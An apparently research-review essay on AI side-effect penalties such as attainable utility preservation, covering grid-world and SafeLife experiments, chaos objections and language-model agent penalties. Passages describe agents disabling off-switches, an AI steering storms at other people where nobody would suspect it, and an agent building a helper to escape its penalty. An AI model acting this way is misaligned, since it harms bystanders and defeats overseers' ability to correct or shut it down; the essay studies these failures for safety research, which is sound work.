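| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The failures mostly match the theory. The agent with the inaction baseline put the vase back, the one with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, and the one penalised only for losses disabled its switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The table is therefore better evidence for using that baseline and counting gains than for attainable utility itself. They expected AUP to scale better, though, because exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states (1,600 pairs in the room with the box), while AUP needs only a few Q-functions.

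Krakovna and colleagues ran a separate comparison, repeating each condition 20 times. In the box-moving test, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the safe route under every baseline. They were also the two measures that failed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but they passed it with the stepwise baseline. In a version of the off-switch test with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains.

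*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarising both papers, calls the agreement encouraging because the two groups wrote their programs separately. It notes one conflict, in which agents using the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone in Krakovna's experiments but disabled it in Turner's.

Success in these tests was easier than it would be in practice. The agents that looked several steps ahead had perfect models of their worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty's weight separately for each test, picking the value that gave the best average performance, which a designer usually couldn't measure in advance. Turner and colleagues used one default weight, λ, but found that performance depended on its value. Finishing the task ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. When λ was small,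 side effects returned in the Options test.

### From toy worlds to later versions

The method began with these experiments, and later work has changed its scale and purpose. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to much larger simulated worlds and needed only one random auxiliary goal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), added a formal definition of the side-effect problem and focused more on agents that seek power.

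Recent papers borrow parts of AUP's design. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the AUP penalty, including the penalty on gains, and applies it to supervising AI systems whose reward may be wrong. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* keeps the stepwise baseline and Q-value comparison but penalises only negative effects. This leaves the agent free to improve its surroundings, but removing the penalty on gains also removes the reason AUP gives an agent to leave an off-switch alone.

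### How the world fares and what the agent can do

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure and AUP both use a collection of goals. The first estimates how good the future will be by many standards, given what the AI will actually do, while AUP estimates how well the AI could do on each goal if it tried. An action can therefore have a large impact by either measure and a small one by the other.

| What the AI does | Change in how good the future is | Change in what the AI could achieve |
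|---|---|---|
| Obtains the password to every account in a bank but will never use it | none | large |
| Empties a public swimming pool that it could refill in an hour but won't | large for swimmers | almost none |

AUP guards against the first act, which could start a catastrophe. It does little to prevent the second, even if one of the auxiliary goals is a full swimming pool, because the AI could still refill the pool. That ability doesn't help the people who came to swim unless they can get the AI to use it.

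Turner chose the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's. Protecting people's abilities directly is difficult, partly because people can misjudge their own abilities. Turner gives the example of an AI that tries to keep a person's estimate of their prospects high. If the person is about to realise that they are driving towards a cliff, the AI has a reason to distract them.

The more closely an agent's abilities are tied to the things people care about, the better they work as a stand-in for those things. A factory robot needs the same floor and machines as the workers, so damage to the floor or machines usually changes the robot's attainable utilities. Turner wrote in a note added in 2021 to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post about the experiments, that effects far from the agent, such as across the world, need not change its attainable utilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child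 Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options. It proposes that the AI instead first rule out acts that would harm the people in its care, then pursue its own objective among the acts that remain.

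## Do attainable-utility penalties escape the objection?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent only for changing how well it could do on its auxiliary goals. An AI that cools a data centre will change next year's storms, but it will still be able to run pumps, stack boxes or make paperclips about as well as before. AUP therefore seems to avoid penalising the AI for the storms, without designers having to list them as effects to ignore.

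Krakovna made a case of this kind in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started in 2019. She wrote that in a chaotic world every action is irreversible, and so is inaction, because each leads to different states. An agent in such a world can still keep its options open. Breaking a vase, for example, makes it harder to meet a goal that rewards vases, however the air moves. The relative reachability penalty would be at its maximum for every action if it used exact states, because after any act the agent could no longer reach the states it could have reached by waiting.

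She expected that chaos wouldn't matter if designers could find a set of goals that irrelevant details don't dominate. Irrelevant details were at the top of her list of concerns, and chaos was at the bottom.

### Two ports and a storm

Whether the penalty reacts to chaos depends on what the agent can predict and what it can control. Suppose a storm will strike either the east port or the west port on 1 July, with equal probability, and no ship can unload in a storm. An AI is deciding whether to run its pumps now, months earlier. It has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point (all figures here are invented):

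- keep ten crates stacked in a warehouse
- land a cargo at either port on 1 July
- land a cargo at the east port on 1 July

**The AI can't predict the chaos.** It knows that its waste heat may move the storm, but not in which direction. Whether or not it runs the pumps, the crates are worth 1 point. The either-port goal is also worth 1 either way, because an ordinary forecast in late June will show which port is calm, in time to redirect the ship. The east-port goal is worth 0.5 either way. No attainable utility changes, so the penalty is 0.

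**The AI predicts the chaos but can't control it.** The AI now knows that the storm will hit the west port if the AI waits and the east port if it runs the pumps. Running the pumps therefore lowers the attainable value of the east-port goal from 1 to 0. The other two goals still don't change, since the AI can send the ship west. Dividing the change of 1 by the 3 points attainable under inaction gives a penalty of about 0.33. If the AI had thousands of goals like the east-port one, each about a different storm, almost any act would change about half of them. A careful act would then have much the same penalty as a careless one, so the objection would apply again.

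**It can predict and control.** After running the pumps, the AI can make further small adjustments, such as changing the pumps' timing. Suppose each possible adjustment has a 50% chance of sending the storm back west, and the AI can tell which ones would. If it has n adjustments to choose from, the average loss on the east-port goal is 0.5ⁿ. That is 1 with no adjustments, 0.125 with three and about 0.001 with ten, at which point the penalty has practically vanished again.

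Prediction without control is therefore less common than it sounds. An agent that can work out how one small act would affect the weather months ahead can probably work out the effects of other small acts, and choosing among them gives it some control over the weather. But a storm due in a few hours is easy to forecast and nearly impossible to move. The same is true of a later storm if the agent has no chance to act again.

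Turner's 2018 proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, covers the extreme case with what he calls the Omni Test. An AI suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe, and a good measure should still leave it no way to have a large influence while appearing to have a small one. Such an AI can undo anything, so none of its acts changes an attainable utility. Even making one paperclip, the reference act that sets the unit of impact, has zero impact. When that unit is zero, Turner's rule gives every act except waiting a prohibitive penalty, so the AI does nothing. He calls this result trivial and unrepresentative.

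The scale that Turner and colleagues used in their later experiments has no such safeguard. It divides the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility, which would be very high for an all-powerful AI. A penalty of zero divided by a large number is still zero, so the AI would act as if it had no penalty.

### Which goals bring the weather back?

According to Turner and colleagues, an AUP agent becomes sensitive to events in proportion to their relevance to its auxiliary goals. How much the weather matters to the agent therefore depends on which auxiliary goals the designer chooses. Krakovna thought that randomly chosen goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, because most of the ways two states can differ are differences in those arrangements.

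We can test this with the room and the box. The robot could create 40 different arrangements of the room, but only 10 after pushing the box into the corner. Suppose there are also many possible weather patterns, and the robot can foresee how its movements will change the pattern but can't choose it. The table gives the average change in attainable utility, before scaling, for three kinds of random goal. Scores run from 0 to 1.

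| What a random goal scores | Going round the box | Pushing the box into the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of the room only | 0 | 0.067 |
| Each combination of room and weather | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| 99% weather, 1% room | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Chaos doesn't affect goals that score only the room. Goals that are mostly about the weather saturate the penalty, as Krakovna feared. The result in the middle row is more surprising. Each of these goals gives an independent random score to each combination of weather and room arrangement, so a change of weather changes the score of every arrangement. But the robot can pick the best of 40 arrangements for whatever weather it gets, and the best of 40 random scores is nearly always high. The push still has about three times the penalty of the careful route, because it leaves the robot only ten arrangements to pick from.

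Random goals over fine detail can therefore work if the agent can compensate for the detail, but they fail if the detail outweighs everything the agent can influence. Failure seems more likely in the real world, because what a robot in a room can control is very small compared with the atmosphere. If the robot couldn't predict the weather, going round the box would have no penalty in any row.

A designer can instead choose goals about broad features. Suppose the data-centre AI has 100 goals, each to keep a different place on a coast free of hurricane damage. It foresees that normal cooling will move next year's only hurricane from one of these places to another, and that it can't prevent this. Normal cooling therefore changes whether two goals are attainable, and 99 were attainable under inaction, so the scaled penalty is 2/99, or about 0.02. An ice age that ruins the whole coast makes all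 99 unattainable, so its penalty is 1. With the same task scores as before (8 for normal cooling and 10 for the ice age), the AI cools normally for any penalty weight λ from about 2 to 400.

This is a much better result than a plain state-difference measure gives, even though the AI can predict the hurricane. But the designer got it by choosing goals that count damage to places and ignore the arrangement of clouds, which is another form of coarse-graining. The same goals fail if the AI aims the hurricane at a large city to make cooling easier. This also changes two goals out of 100, so the penalty is the same as for an accident. A designer could give the city more weight, but that requires knowing what people value.

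### Is the measure independent of the description?

Turner disputes the idea that AUP needs the right description of the world. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists the properties he expected AUP to have, including independence from human values and from any particular description of the world. In the discussion with Krakovna, he compared AUP to a calculator. The physical state of the solar system determines what a calculator displays, but the calculation isn't about the solar system. Likewise, he said, the state of the world determines what an agent can achieve, but AUP isn't about the state of the world.

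He also answered the worry about air molecules. In the version he proposed for real agents, a goal scores the agent's history of actions and observations, so molecules matter only if they affect what the agent observes. His example was random goals that score the colours of pixels in a camera image. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, an agent pursuing a goal that penalises yellow can look at another part of the room, so the paint hardly changes what it can attain.

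This works for a camera in a room, but an AI that receives satellite images observes the weather in detail, and a random goal defined on those images would mostly concern clouds. Limiting what the agent can perceive is also dangerous because, as Krakovna pointed out, poisonous gas in a room can be hard to perceive too. And if an agent can control its own inputs, it can meet a goal about blue pixels by showing its camera a blue card. This makes its attainable utility independent of the weather, but also of whether a town is still standing.

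Rohin Shah, who took part in the discussion, distinguished two things that had been conflated. One is Turner's theory that people find an event important when it changes what they can get. The other is AUP itself, which has to use a substitute set of goals because nobody can write down the true one. The theory explains why people don't care about displaced air, but it doesn't guarantee that a substitute set will be equally insensitive to it.

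After talking to Shah, Krakovna worked out when AUP would stay the same under different descriptions. Her example was a goal that rewards having a vase in the room. If the designer refines the description to distinguish blue vases from green ones, the goal scores both the same, so the penalty doesn't change. But a random goal defined on the finer description may score them differently, in which case changing a vase's colour affects the penalty. She concluded that AUP is independent of the description only if its goals are defined on the coarsest description that still separates everything people value differently. She added that relative reachability has the same property if it measures access to groups of states instead of single states.

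Turner comes close to agreeing in his notes to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He writes that a description is adequate as long as it can represent what a person cares about, and that treating everything as a single state would be ridiculous. This is a mild requirement for his theory of human judgements, since people already have such a description, but a machine's designer has to supply one.

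Filan doubted that the impact measure would still be useful after this. He suggested that choosing a description close enough to the human one might take as much human input as teaching the AI human values outright, and that designers who had supplied that much could do without the penalty. Krakovna asked only that designing an impact measure be easier than learning human values in full. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* gave a reason to think it would be. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, but slightly wrong auxiliary goals need not be as harmful, because the agent only has to remain able to pursue them. In the coast example, an agent whose list included only 90 of the 100 places would still be penalised heavily for causing an ice age.

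### Expectations and abilities

Unlike a state-difference measure, AUP compares expected values, and it compares what the agent could do rather than what happens. The port example shows how each difference helps. In the table, the waste heat moves the storm in a way the AI can't predict. Each figure is the average gap between running the pumps and waiting.

| What the penalty compares | Gap between the actual worlds | Gap between expected values |
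|---|---|---|
| Whether the storm hits the east port | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ability to land a cargo at the east port | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ability to land a cargo at either port | 0 | 0 |

Taking expectations removes the gap in the first two rows. Any penalty that compares predictions would do the same, so AUP has no special advantage here. Taking expectations also stops helping once the AI can forecast the storm.

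In the last row, the gap is zero even between the actual worlds, because the agent can adapt. This is what AUP adds to the comparison of predictions, and it protects the penalty from chaos even if the AI becomes a perfect forecaster. The protection works only for goals that the agent can meet in more than one way, with enough time to change its plans. The agent's flexibility may also be a poor guide to anyone else's, since people who live beside the east port can't move their houses the way a shipping company can switch ports.

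### If the only goal is survival

In 2019 Turner asked Krakovna and Filan what would happen if an AUP agent had just one auxiliary goal, its own survival, scored 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 after it is switched off. *Towards a New Impact Measure* had suggested this goal as a direct measure of the agent's power. Turner suspected that AUP works for advanced agents because power helps with almost any goal, so that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters.

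Krakovna replied that her worry about air molecules didn't apply to this goal, since it isn't random. Turner had asked Filan specifically about his chaotic test cases, and Filan answered with a general dilemma. He said that choosing auxiliary goals amounts to choosing a description of the world. If that description differs too much from the one people care about, either the agent can't have any realistic impact, or the penalty won't prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.

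Neither of them worked through the cases, but the survival goal seems to do well on "Chaotic Weather". Normal cooling doesn't noticeably change how likely the AI is to stay on. An ice age probably does, since it would threaten the power supply and give people a strong reason to reach for the off-switch. The result for "Chaotic Hurricanes" is worse. The penalty depends on who is in the hurricane's way and who finds out:

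| What the AI's act does | Change in its chance of staying on |
|---|---|
| Moves a hurricane in a way it can't predict | 0 |
| Sends a hurricane to a distant city, and nobody suspects the AI | 0 |
| Does the same, with a 20% chance that people find out and switch it off | 0.2 |
| Sends a hurricane to its own power station, which then has a 50% chance of failing | 0.5 |

An attainable-utility penalty discourages an AI from causing storms near its own power supply, but not storms that strike other people. Turner argued that agents with this penalty would take great care not to change the chance that people shut them down. He added that designers could strengthen this effect by committing to shut an agent down early only if they saw it misbehave. An agent would then do something small and bad only if it was practically sure nobody would discover it.

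That is weak protection against steering through chaos, because such steering is unusually hard to discover. Even people who noticed extra storms would have little reason to blame a cooling system.

Survival isn't entirely immune to the butterfly effect either. Suppose a committee will vote in ten years on whether to keep the AI, and the vote will be nearly tied. If the AI can't predict the result, it will put its chance of survival at about 50% whatever it does. But if it could predict the result, each small act might change that chance from 1 to 0 or back, and the penalty would again apply to careful and careless acts alike. Turner described a milder version in 2018, writing that noise alone makes most actions shift the probability of shutdown by a tiny amount in the long run. He thought this would help by making the agent less likely to do things people might disapprove of.

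### Storms aimed at other people

A designer could add the goal of keeping the distant city undamaged, but the AI might still destroy the city without being penalised. Suppose a hurricane is heading for an empty marsh and the AI redirects it to the city. If the AI could still turn the hurricane away later, it remains able to keep the city safe, so AUP may register no change when the AI redirects it. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the strike then becomes part of what will happen if the AI does nothing, so letting the hurricane continue has no penalty.

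The remedy is to simulate a long wait before comparing the AI's abilities, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. If the wait extends past the hurricane's arrival, the city is already in ruins when the abilities are compared, and the full loss counts toward the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure based on many utility functions doesn't need this remedy, because it depends on what the AI will actually do, not on whether the AI could have saved the city.

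| Penalty | The AI can't predict where its heat sends the hurricane | It foresees a strike on the city and can't prevent it | It aims at the city and could still turn the hurricane away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, survival only (nobody suspects the AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUP, undamaged city, short wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AUP, undamaged city, wait lasting past the strike | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Many utility functions, including one for damage to the city | 0 | 1 | 1 |

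The many-utilities measure is stricter in other respects. It counts only the largest change, so one badly chosen function is enough to push it to its maximum. If the collection included a function for each of the 100 places on the coast, an AI that foresaw any movement of the hurricane between them would get the maximum penalty, whereas AUP's total over 100 goals gave it 0.02. The agent's ability to adapt doesn't reduce the penalty either. If one of the functions valued dry weather at the east port on 1 July, a plan to use the other port would make no difference.

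*Towards a New Impact Measure* also includes the idea of using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal, although Turner didn't propose this for storms. In "Chaotic Hurricanes", aiming the storms makes the data centre easier to cool for years. This increases how well the AI could do at cooling, and AUP penalises increases. The penalty would then rise with the benefit the AI expected from aiming the storms, while storms that made no difference to cooling would go unpenalised. The method misses benefits that the AI has already collected by the time its abilities are compared, because attainable utility covers only what the AI can still gain.

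Turner also suggested a check on the agent's intentions, which would penalise any act that doesn't advance its task. The check is meant to catch acts whose only purpose is to lower the penalty. It wouldn't catch an AI that times the start of its pumps to influence a distant storm, since starting the pumps also helps cool the building.

Armstrong raised a different problem with judging an agent by its own abilities. An agent could build a powerful helper that shares its goal, then let the helper restrict the agent so that the agent's attainable utilities stay at what they would have been had it done nothing. The helper could steer storms or do anything else, and the penalty would not reflect the helper's power.

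Turner doesn't claim that AUP prevents every harm to other people. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that he has no approach that reliably keeps AI agents from seeking power. In his comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he says AUP is meant to penalise behaviour that catastrophically disempowers people. A hurricane that destroys one town might not count as such a catastrophe. A participant in the 2019 discussion concluded from this lower standard that if an AI is safe only because of AUP, people shouldn't use it to invent a better widget or advance someone's career, and should keep it for work on risks so large that lesser accidents are worth accepting.

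## What have experiments in chaotic environments shown?

Most early experiments on impact measures used worlds of a few squares, where a broken vase stays broken and little else changes. These experiments gave no evidence about penalties in a world where small changes spread, so researchers turned to the mathematician John Conway's simulation, the Game of Life.

### One changed cell

The Game of Life runs by itself on a grid of squares, or cells, each of which is alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells change together at each step:

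- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life.
- A living cell with two or three living neighbours stays alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

*Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (2025) repeats Gardner's list of Conway's aims. Conway wanted simple starting patterns that would change for a long time before they faded away, settled into a fixed shape or began to repeat. Four living cells in a square, called a block, never change. Three in a row, called a blinker, switch between horizontal and vertical at every step. A glider is a group of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps, and some larger patterns produce gliders forever.

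Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, examined how flipping a single cell affects common patterns. If one of a block's own cells dies, the block re-forms at the next step. But if any one of 28 dead cells around it comes to life, the block changes permanently. Sixteen of those cells make it vanish, eight turn it into a six-cell beehive, and four turn it into a five-cell boat. Some flips near other common patterns set off the growth of the R-pentomino, a five-cell shape that keeps changing for 1,103 steps and sends out six gliders. On an infinite empty board, those gliders never stop, so one flipped cell can have effects at any distance. On small boards with joined edges, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found no pattern that could survive occasional random flips indefinitely.

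In 2012, a commenter on Armstrong's post about reduced impact asked to start with a much simpler world, Conway's Game of Life. An AI could set the cells in a 5-by-5 patch however it liked, while the rest of the board followed the usual rules. Someone could then run the board with and without the AI and compare the results. A glider fits inside such a patch, so the AI could launch one and destroy a block far away. A count of changed cells would depend largely on what the glider happened to hit.

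### A board with a task

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI turned the Game of Life into a test for learning agents. The agent walks around a 26-by-26 board whose opposite edges join. At each step it can move one square, or create or remove one living cell next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area and one point for each red cell it removes, and it loses those points if its work comes undone. After completing half of its task, it can leave through an exit.

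The board also has green patterns, which stand in for the vase. They don't affect the agent's reward, but they are often right next to its targets and break easily. The agent freezes the eight squares around it, so it can ruin a moving pattern just by walking past.

Some levels contain *spawners*, which create yellow cells at random. The yellow region soon grows back after the agent walks through it, but a broken green oscillator stays broken. In one kind of level, the agent has to cross one or the other to reach the exit, and a careful agent should choose the yellow region. The yellow cells resemble the weather in that a disturbance changes their arrangement but not their usual number.

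Single snapshots wouldn't show which changes last. If the agent left a blinker intact but one step out of phase, a snapshot would show two cells missing and two extra. In the yellow region, two snapshots would differ even if the agent had never gone near it.

SafeLife therefore compares averages. After the agent finishes, the program lets the board keep running and samples 1,000 states. It does the same with a copy of the board in which the agent never acted. It then calculates how often each square held a green cell in each run. The out-of-phase blinker now counts as unchanged, because each of its squares is alive equally often in both runs.

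The side-effect score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two sets of averages, which is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts for about 0.20, by five squares about 0.76, and by twenty squares nearly 1. Adding or removing a cell counts for 1.

Averaging over one long run can replace averaging over many random runs only if the board's initial arrangement soon stops affecting its later states. Wainwright and Eckersley think this is approximately true, because patterns settle or regrow in far fewer than 1,000 steps. The small board also rules out rare structures that travel forever and leave debris behind. Even so, two untouched boards with spawners differ by about 10% of the usual number of random cells. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so halving it would take 4,000 states instead of 1,000.

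The researchers used this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells specifically. They wanted to find out whether an agent would spare things that nobody had told it to protect.

### A penalty on every changed cell

Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents without a penalty for side effects. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their tasks, but the agents didn't become safer as their skill improved further.

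They then added a simple state-difference measure, which subtracted a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its state at the start. (The agent's own position and its targets didn't count.) On boards without spawners, this helped a little. At a penalty weight of 1, agents completed 70% of the removal task instead of 76%, and damage to green patterns fell from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum. The results were very different on boards with spawners:

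| Penalty weight | Share of removal task completed | Change to green patterns | Change to yellow region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

An untouched yellow region scores about 0.1, so at a penalty weight of 0.5 the agent had suppressed nearly all the random growth. It stayed in the level for an average of 988 of 1,000 steps, compared with 131 for the agent without a penalty. At a weight of 1.5 it did almost nothing. None of the tested weights produced an agent that was both useful and careful.

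These are small-scale versions of two failures that critics had predicted: an AI that takes control of its surroundings to keep them from changing, and an AI that never acts. However, the choice of baseline explains much of the result. The penalty compared the board with its starting state, and the spawners would have changed the board even if the agent had stood still. In a world without chaos, agents took the sushi off the conveyor belt for the same reason. The experiment is strong evidence against using the starting state as a baseline when the surroundings keep changing, but Wainwright and Eckersley didn't train agents with an inaction baseline for comparison.

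### One auxiliary goal

In 2020, Turner and colleagues used SafeLife to test attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could do on auxiliary goals. In earlier grid worlds, they had created these goals by giving every state a random score. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn scores that follow no pattern.

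In this experiment, the agent produced its own auxiliary goal rather than being given one. It first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each picture of the board into a single number, from which the network could roughly reconstruct the picture. Raising this number became the agent's only auxiliary goal. During the next million steps, another network learned to estimate how well the agent could raise the number from any situation. Neither network was given any information that green cells mattered. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty on actions that changed this estimate.

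Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and were trained with standard methods, one with PPO and the other with DQN. The third was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. The fourth used AUP with a cruder goal, a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken picture.

The four tasks were creating patterns on an easy still board, removing patterns from an easy still board, creating patterns on a still board with more green cells, and creating patterns near spawners. The table's percentages compare AUP with the PPO agent without a penalty.

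| Task | AUP: reward | AUP: side effects | Penalty on changed cells, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create, easy board | higher | 28% | less reward, similarly few side effects |
| Remove, easy board | about the same | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Create, more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Create, with spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

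AUP did especially well on the board with spawners, where its agent also finished in two thirds of the time. The agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically on that board. On the still boards, the simple penalty was hard to beat at preventing side effects, because nothing changed unless the agent changed it.

This is the best evidence from the experiments covered here that an attainable-utility penalty can work in a world that keeps changing unpredictably. It doesn't show that the AUP agent coped with the spawners because its penalty measured abilities. The AUP agent also compared each action with doing nothing, while the agent with the simple penalty compared the board with its starting state. Either difference could explain the result.

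The test also favoured AUP. The agent couldn't know which cells a spawner would create, so its estimate of what it could achieve had to average over the possibilities. It was like the AI that doesn't know which port the storm will hit, so moving the storm doesn't change its penalty.

### Where AUP did badly

On the removal task, AUP prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. On the board with more green cells, its agents earned less than agents without a penalty and averaged about 780 steps per level instead of 472. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes the study as showing that AUP works in complex environments without sacrificing performance on the intended task, but that is true of only three of the four tasks.

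The penalty weight still needed tuning. Turner and colleagues normally raised it gradually to 0.1 during training. When they raised it to 0.5 instead, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

In the earlier grid worlds, adding more random auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals unexpectedly did worse than agents with one. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this. They suspected that one goal was often enough because breaking a pattern lowers what an agent can achieve on many different goals. They also suspected that the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn its task, which would explain how AUP could increase the reward.

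The agents trained on sets of eight levels and were scored on those same levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. In separate runs on the easy creation task, AUP earned 98% of the reward with just over half of the side effects, compared with only 28% of the side effects in the main experiment. The size of the benefit therefore depends a lot on which levels the agent gets. Still, even the worst AUP setting in a comparison of level counts and encodings had fewer side effects than no penalty. AUP also does nothing to prevent damage while the agent is still learning.

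In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, published later in 2020, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright trained one agent only to avoid side effects. They trained a second agent to do the task, with a penalty for actions that the first agent would be unlikely to choose. The penalty measured the distance between the two agents' choices instead of the distance between states of the world.

Miret and colleagues tested agents with a cautious partner on still boards and on boards that changed by themselves. An agent with SafeLife's ordinary penalty failed to learn the removal task on changing boards, and had few side effects only because it did so little. The agents with a cautious partner learned the task. A partner trained only on still boards also worked on changing ones, so what it had learned was not specific to one task or kind of board. But the partner was trained directly on SafeLife's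 side-effect signal, while AUP got its results without that information. On the creation task on changing boards, agents with the ordinary penalty did about as well as agents whose partner had trained only on still boards, but worse than agents whose partner trained alongside them.

### What SafeLife leaves out

A tiny disturbance in the atmosphere can grow through small eddies into whole weather systems, but the Game of Life has no comparable process. The smallest possible change is one cell, and its influence spreads by at most one square per step, so it can reach every square of a 26-by-26 board within 13 steps. An attempt at a level ends after about 1,000 steps, so these tests don't resemble an agent whose acts alter the weather for decades.

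The agents also couldn't predict the chaos. In the AUP study, each agent saw the 25 by 25 squares around it and used a small neural network to choose its next action. It had no simulator to try out plans in. These experiments therefore don't test the case where the objection is most serious for AUP, in which an agent can foresee effects it can't control. They also don't test steering through chaos.

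SafeLife could support such a test. A board without spawners follows fixed rules and takes little compute to simulate, so an agent with an exact simulator could predict every effect of changing a cell. Wainwright and Eckersley didn't want to give agents the full simulator during training, but they thought it promising to study agents that learn an approximate one.

There are no people on the board, so nobody reacts to the agent, competes with it or decides to switch it off, and a changed pattern can't lead to a different election result or a different child being born. The designers also decided in advance that green patterns matter and yellow ones don't, a judgement that a general impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

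### Penalties on language-model agents

Some recent penalties for language-model agents apply to particular actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to do tasks by typing commands into a real computer system, isolated so that mistakes did no outside harm. A program checked each command against fixed rules and subtracted points for destructive ones, such as deleting a database. The model also received a reward for completing its task.

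With the penalty, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model issued about 13 productive commands per attempt instead of 4, so the drop didn't come merely from doing less. But it completed only about 10% of its tasks with the penalty and 12% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Li and Shi acknowledge they still need to test the method on a highly capable model.

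They also found a version of paralysis they call the "inaction trap". When they trained a model on penalties alone, with no reward for completing the task, its success rate fell to zero in every run. They recommend penalising specific bad actions, but never a lack of progress, and giving credit for the safe alternative, such as checking a condition before acting.

The butterfly effect doesn't interfere with a penalty like this, because deleting a database breaks the rule regardless of its later effects. But designers have to write the list of forbidden actions that impact measures were meant to replace. Li and Shi chose their rules by hand and describe finding them automatically as an open problem.

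A more general list can classify tools by what they do. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. The agent must ask the user before doing anything irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because people will have read it, but a plain distance between database states would treat it as one more record.

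Kovalenko and Redchych found that training a model to avoid bad calls gave no benefit beyond training it on good examples. The model's habit of asking first also carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. They describe an earlier test, AppWorld, that checks the final state of a database for unintended changes. This check is closer to a state-difference measure, and it is practical in a simulated office because one stray record doesn't alter all the others. But AppWorld uses the check to grade agents, not as a penalty in their objective.

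*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has the most general penalty of these systems. The penalty adds up how much several evaluators' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The evaluators can be smaller language models or simple safety checks. None of these three training or oversight methods penalises a general distance between world states. An evaluator that checks whether a software change stays within its assigned scope won't be affected by displaced air, but the penalty will miss any harm that no evaluator checks for.
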